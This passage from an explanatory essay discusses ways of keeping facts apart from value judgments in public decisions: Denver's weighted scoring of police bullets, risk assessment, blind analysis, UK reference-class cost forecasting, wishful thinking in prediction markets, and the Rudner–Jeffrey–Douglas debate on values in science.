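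Council members, officials and other citizens rated how acceptable they would find a series of hypothetical bullets. They knew only three things about each bullet: its stopping effectiveness, the severity of the injuries it caused and its threat to bystanders. From these ratings, Hammond and Adelman calculated how much weight each person gave to each of the three. Because the bullets were hypothetical, it was hard for anyone to adjust their weights to help a particular product. Separately, five specialists in firearms and wounds rated 80 real bullets on the same three scales, without choosing between them. A formula then combined the two sets of judgments:

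acceptability = w₁ × stopping effectiveness + w₂ × mildness of wounds + w₃ × safety of bystanders

People disagreed about the weights, so the city weighted all three equally. The invented ratings below, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), show how this can settle an argument.

| Bullet | Stopping | Mild wounds | Bystanders | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
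| Old bullet | 30 | 60 | 40 | 43 | 36 | 51 |
| Police proposal | 80 | 25 | 60 | 55 | 69 | 41 |
| Third bullet | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 64 |

Between the first two bullets, people who care most about stopping attackers prefer one and people who care most about limiting wounds prefer the other. The third bullet is the favourite of those who care most about wounds and a close second for those who care most about stopping attackers.

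Both sides in Denver had assumed that a bullet that stops people better must also injure them more, but the specialists' ratings showed that this was not always true. Using the formula led to a hollow-point bullet that stopped people better than the old one without causing worse injuries. The council approved it and the police adopted it, though they had proposed a different bullet.

This is one dispute, with no comparison case to show what would have happened otherwise. It was also easier to settle than many, because a bullet existed that suited both sides. If more stopping power had always meant worse wounds, the formula would have clarified the disagreement about weights without resolving it.

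### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

In the early 1980s, critics accused American agencies that regulate chemicals of adjusting their estimates of risk to fit the policies they wanted. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a US National Research Council report on the problem, distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it in light of costs, laws and politics.

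The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to. Finally, they combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. The committee wanted agencies to write the assessment down and publish it before deciding what to do, so that outsiders could tell the assessment from the decision. But it opposed moving assessors into a separate organisation, where they might lose touch with the decisions their work was meant to inform.

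It also recognised that assessors have to make choices the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose that 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and that people are exposed to 0.1 units. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, it is 1 in 10,000 for people, or 100 cases in a city of a million. If doses below 1 unit are harmless, there are no cases. An experiment with a few hundred rats could not detect a risk of 1 in 10,000, so assessors have to choose an assumption. The committee recommended that agencies set these assumptions in general guidelines, so that assessors would not choose a new one for each chemical, knowing what result it would give.

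A more formal proposal from the same period was the science court, in which scientists would argue the facts of a dispute before a panel of scientific judges and leave the policy to others. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) gives the example of an opponent of apple juice who might argue that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. Defenders of apple juice would struggle to prove that it has no effect at all, so the judges' ruling may depend on which side has to prove its case, which isn't a question of fact.

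Two later National Research Council committees asked for more contact between assessors and the people who use their work. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a technically sound assessment is of little use if it answers the wrong question. Experts might estimate cancer deaths, for example, when people living near a waste site are more worried about birth defects. The committee wanted the people affected to help frame the question from the start, with analysis and discussion alternating after that. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added that some assessments had taken a decade or more, and advised agencies to list the options for dealing with a hazard first and then estimate the risk under each.

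Neither committee wanted managers to tell assessors what to find. In Denver, too, the city supplied the three scales, and the specialists would have wasted their time rating bullets on qualities that nobody cared about. But people who help frame a question usually have hopes about the answer, and regular meetings give them more chances to pass those hopes on. Nobody has compared these arrangements in an experiment, so the case for them comes from experience and argument.

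### Hiding the answer

Assigning fact-finding to scientists doesn't help if the scientists want a particular answer. People look harder for faults in unwelcome evidence. For example, a physicist whose measurement disagrees with theory will naturally look for a mistake. If she stops looking once the number agrees, her published results will be biased toward what she expected.

In blind analysis, physicists prevent this by hiding the answer from themselves until they have fixed their method. One technique is to add a secret number to the result. Suppose theory predicts 12.4, and two ways of analysing the data give 12.4 and 12.9. With a secret number of −3.7, the analysts see 8.7 and 9.2. They can see that the two methods differ by 0.5 and look for the reason, but they cannot tell which method agrees with the theory. When they are satisfied with the method, they subtract the secret number and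 publish the result, whatever it is. In searches for rare events, physicists instead hide the part of the data where the event would appear and use the rest to choose their rules for rejecting false signals.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle using a very precise clock. Two people outside the team set the clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the true rate secret. The team spent years checking its analysis without knowing the answer, and learned the rate in 2021 only after voting that the work was finished. The result agreed with an earlier experiment and differed from the leading theoretical prediction of the time.

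The psychologist Robert MacCoun reviewed evidence of bias among researchers and their readers in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998). In a 2015 article in *Nature*, he and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should adopt blind analysis too. In a drug trial, for example, a colleague could relabel the treatment groups at random, so the analyst could clean the data and choose statistical tests without knowing which choices favoured the drug. Blind analysis also lets researchers explore their data before settling on a method, which is harder when they must register every step in advance.

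Blinding can fail when a side effect reveals which patients took the drug, and a researcher working alone has nobody to withhold the information. Blinding also does not fix a poor method, and researchers sometimes find a real mistake only after they have seen the result. They then have to correct it openly and let readers judge. There is little direct evidence of how much bias blind analysis removes, because researchers seldom analyse the same data both blind and unblinded.

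### Correcting official forecasts

A government forecasting the cost of a railway can correct for the errors in its earlier forecasts. In this method, called reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and uses the spread of those errors to adjust the new estimate. It is an official form of the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the basic idea, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg adapted it for public works.

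The method keeps the forecast separate from the decision about how much risk to take. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites Flyvbjerg's figures for rail projects, in which adding 40 per cent to the estimate gives an even chance of staying within budget and adding 68 per cent gives a 90 per cent chance. For a line estimated at £1 billion, past projects provide the odds that a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion will be enough, and ministers decide which to adopt.

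The UK made such adjustments compulsory for large projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires officials who appraise public spending to raise their estimates of cost and time, and lower their estimates of benefits, at the start of an appraisal. They should base these adjustments on their own organisation's past errors or those of similar bodies. If they have no records of past errors, they can use the general percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

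For an unusual building, such as a specialist hospital, officials start by adding 51 per cent to the estimated cost, so a £100 million hospital goes into the appraisal at £151 million. They can reduce the adjustment if they deal with the usual causes of overruns, for instance by hiring only contractors who have built such a hospital before. In the Treasury's worked example, five measures of this kind cost £0.89 million and cut the adjustment to 39 per cent, so the total is about £140 million. The Treasury wants someone independent to check the evidence for a reduction before officials make it.

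The Department for Transport has newer figures for its own projects. The percentages below are from the 2024 version of its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* and are based on past projects studied by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects.

| Type of project | First outline | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
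| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Trains and other vehicles | 61% | 38% | 35% |

An adjustment of this size can change the verdict on a project. Suppose planners expect a road to cost £200 million and bring benefits worth £270 million, or £1.35 for every pound spent. At the first outline, the department would put the cost at £292 million, so the road would bring only 92 pence of benefits per pound. The Treasury tells officials not to reject a project on this ratio alone, because some benefits, such as national security, have no price and decision-makers have to weigh them separately.

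The Treasury also lets officials count a pound as worth more to poorer people, which is a value judgment. The weight for each group is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. For a group with half the national median, an extra £1,000 counts as about £2,460. Officials who use these weights must also present the unweighted figures, so a minister can see how much of a project's value depends on that judgment.

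"Optimism bias" in these documents means any tendency for costs to exceed estimates, whatever the reason. Planners may believe their own hopeful figures, but they may also understate costs deliberately to get a project approved. Cantarelli and colleagues report that other researchers blame the difficulty of forecasting complicated projects more than bias. So an average overrun of 40 per cent isn't evidence that anyone was thinking wishfully.

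### Have the adjustments worked?

The main evaluation, Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), covers 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. They exceeded their budgets by 5 per cent on average, compared with 38 per cent for the 50 projects in the 2002 study. The government had aimed for 50 per cent of projects to stay within budget, and 62 per cent did.

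The fall from 38 to 5 per cent overstates the improvement. The 2002 study covered large public projects of many kinds, not only transport. Its overruns may also have been measured from an earlier stage of planning, when estimates are less reliable. The Treasury's percentages describe errors at the outline business case, whereas Park counted only increases after the design was complete. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst.

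Overruns can also shrink without projects becoming cheaper. A project that costs £138 million is 38 per cent over a budget of £100 million but only 5 per cent over a budget of £131 million. The more realistic budget is still useful, because ministers need to know roughly what each project will cost to compare them properly. But individual forecasts remained poor. One British project came in 58 per cent under budget and another 176 per cent over.

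To check whether forecasting had improved everywhere, Park compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners used other methods. The American budgets were more generous, because planners wanted a 70 per cent chance of staying within them, but only 53 per cent of the projects did. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same standard, British projects finished 4.7 per cent under budget on average and American ones 7.7 per cent over. This supports the method, though the two countries may differ in many other ways, and Park had no American figures from before 2003.

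Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of reference-class forecasting and found generally favourable but mixed results. A long-running study of a large Danish public project found that the method didn't improve the estimates, because people with a stake in the project still influenced the figures. Choosing the comparison group is difficult because a broad group, such as all roads, contains very different projects, while a narrow one may be too small to be informative.

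Planners can also game the adjustment. A planner who knows that officials will add 46 per cent to her estimate, and wants the road to appear to cost £100 million, can submit £68.5 million. The method works against such planners only if someone else checks the original estimate. Generous budgets can raise costs, because managers tend to spend the money available.

Too large a correction leads governments to reject good projects. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank and found that it would have prevented some losses but also ruled out dams worth building, with no overall improvement in economic performance. Projects with poor cost forecasts can still be worthwhile. In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman found that 93 per cent of 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016 had benefits at least equal to their costs.

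### When bets spread a bias

Prediction markets also get forecasts from people who have a stake in being right. Traders buy and sell shares whose value depends on an event, and the price is supposed to combine what they know. But unlike a report under a proper scoring rule, a trade can reflect what someone wants as well as what she believes.

Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, showed how this can mislead other traders. They put 32 students into groups of four to trade shares over a computer. Each share was worth $50 in laboratory money plus two random numbers between −25 and 25. Two traders knew the first number and two knew the second, so each could work out the other number only by watching the price. In some rounds, all four traders received a bonus if the share was worth more than $50 and paid a penalty if it was worth less. In other rounds,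 this was reversed. Nothing they did could affect the bonus.

The students bought more shares when they already stood to gain from a high value, whereas cautious traders would hedge by buying fewer. On average, prices finished $3.38 above the true value when the traders wanted it to be high and $0.83 below when they wanted it to be low. The traders' estimates of the value after trading differed by $3.63 between the two kinds of round.

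Seybert and Bloomfield argue that people bet on what they want even when their beliefs are accurate, and that other traders mistake those bets for information. Suppose a trader knows that her number is +5, sees the price climb to $64, and infers that the other number is +9. If the other number is really +5, the extra $4 came from people hoping for a high value, and she now believes the value is higher than it is.

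Traders in the same group ended up with similar errors, as one would expect if they were misleading each other. But most of the effect came from two of the eight groups. In the other six, the average price gap was only about $1. The bias could reinforce itself in some groups and never develop in others, or the two groups could have been unusual for some other reason.

A second experiment, with 74 students and decks of red and black cards, tested the explanation more directly. For each deck, students would earn 50 cents if a particular colour came up, whatever they did, and they could also bet up to 50 cents on either colour. The first group knew roughly what share of the cards was red, while the others knew only what the first group had done.

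| What students knew about a deck | Share of money bet on the wanted colour | How far they overestimated its chance |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate share of red cards | 69% | −0.7 points |
| First group's bets | 83.5% | 5.5 points |
| First group's probability estimates | 56.4% | −0.5 points |
| Both bets and estimates | 67.8% | 0.2 points |

The first group bet on the outcomes they hoped for but estimated the chances accurately, as in earlier card experiments. People who saw only the bets formed false beliefs, but those who also saw the estimates did not. An organisation that wants to learn from its members' forecasts should therefore ask them for probabilities as well as watching their bets.

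Wishful thinking is likely to distort a market most when everyone wants the same outcome. In an experimental market on the 1988 American presidential election, supporters of each candidate bought shares in their own candidate, but their bets largely cancelled out and neutral traders set the price. A company that runs a market on its own future sales lacks this balance, because nearly all its employees hope that sales will be high. Seybert and Bloomfield caution that larger markets might behave differently from their groups of four. More traders could dilute the bias, or make it worse if each knew less and relied more on the others.

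### Can anyone establish facts without making value judgments?

Most of these arrangements assume that scientists can report the facts and leave the values to others. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, a scientist should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

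The expected-utility rule makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the harm from accepting it if it is false, and R the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less expected harm when (1 − p)A is smaller than pR, which means when

p > A ÷ (A + R)

If poisoning patients is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe drug, the scientist should accept that the drug is safe only if p is above 0.999. If selling faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, p need only be above 0.8. A probability of 0.95 would therefore justify selling the buckles but not the drug.

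Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. He proposed splitting decision analysis between two people, with the scientist reporting a probability, such as 0.95, and the manufacturer or regulator deciding whether that is high enough. He added that a scientist often can't know how bad a mistake would be, because people will use the same finding in different ways. Wrongly judging a batch of polio vaccine to be free of contamination is much worse if the vaccine goes to children than if it goes to pets, so no single standard of acceptance could suit both uses.

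Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That answers Rudner logically, but a published probability also depends on many earlier decisions to accept claims, such as that an instrument was working or that a cell was cancerous.

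The philosopher Heather Douglas built her objection on those earlier decisions. She notes that people widely agree that values affect which projects scientists choose and limit the methods they may use, for example on human subjects. She argues that scientists also need values within the research itself, wherever they must make an uncertain choice that could cause harm if it is wrong. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers over about 12 years and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were ambiguous. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks regulating a chemical too strictly, while not counting it risks leaving people unprotected.

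Jeffrey's defenders can reply that the pathologists should report the doubtful slides separately. This works when there are few such choices, and it resembles the Treasury's rule that officials must show their figures with and without income weights. But a large study involves hundreds of choices, and no reader could follow every combination. Scientists have to make most of these choices themselves, so Douglas is right that they can't leave all the value judgments to someone else.

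She holds that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that they may not treat wanting a result as a reason to think it true. Invented figures for 50 rats given a chemical and 50 untreated rats illustrate the difference.

| How the pathologist counts doubtful slides | Exposed rats with tumours | Unexposed rats with tumours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never as tumours | 10 (20%) | 4 (8%) | 12 points |
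| Always as tumours | 16 (32%) | 10 (20%) | 12 points |
| As tumours only in exposed rats | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) | 24 points |

A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger can reasonably choose the second rule, and one who worries most about false alarms can choose the first. The choice changes how many tumours the study reports, but either rule treats the two groups alike. The third rule doubles the apparent effect of the chemical. A pathologist who wants the chemical banned might follow it without noticing, since she could find a reason for how she classified each slide.

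So values can properly influence what scientists study, which mistakes they try hardest to avoid and how much evidence they require before acting, but they should not influence scientists' judgement of which answer the evidence supports. Blind analysis is a practical way to enforce that limit. If the pathologist states her rule before she begins and does not know which rats received the chemical, she can be as cautious as she likes about public health but cannot favour either result.
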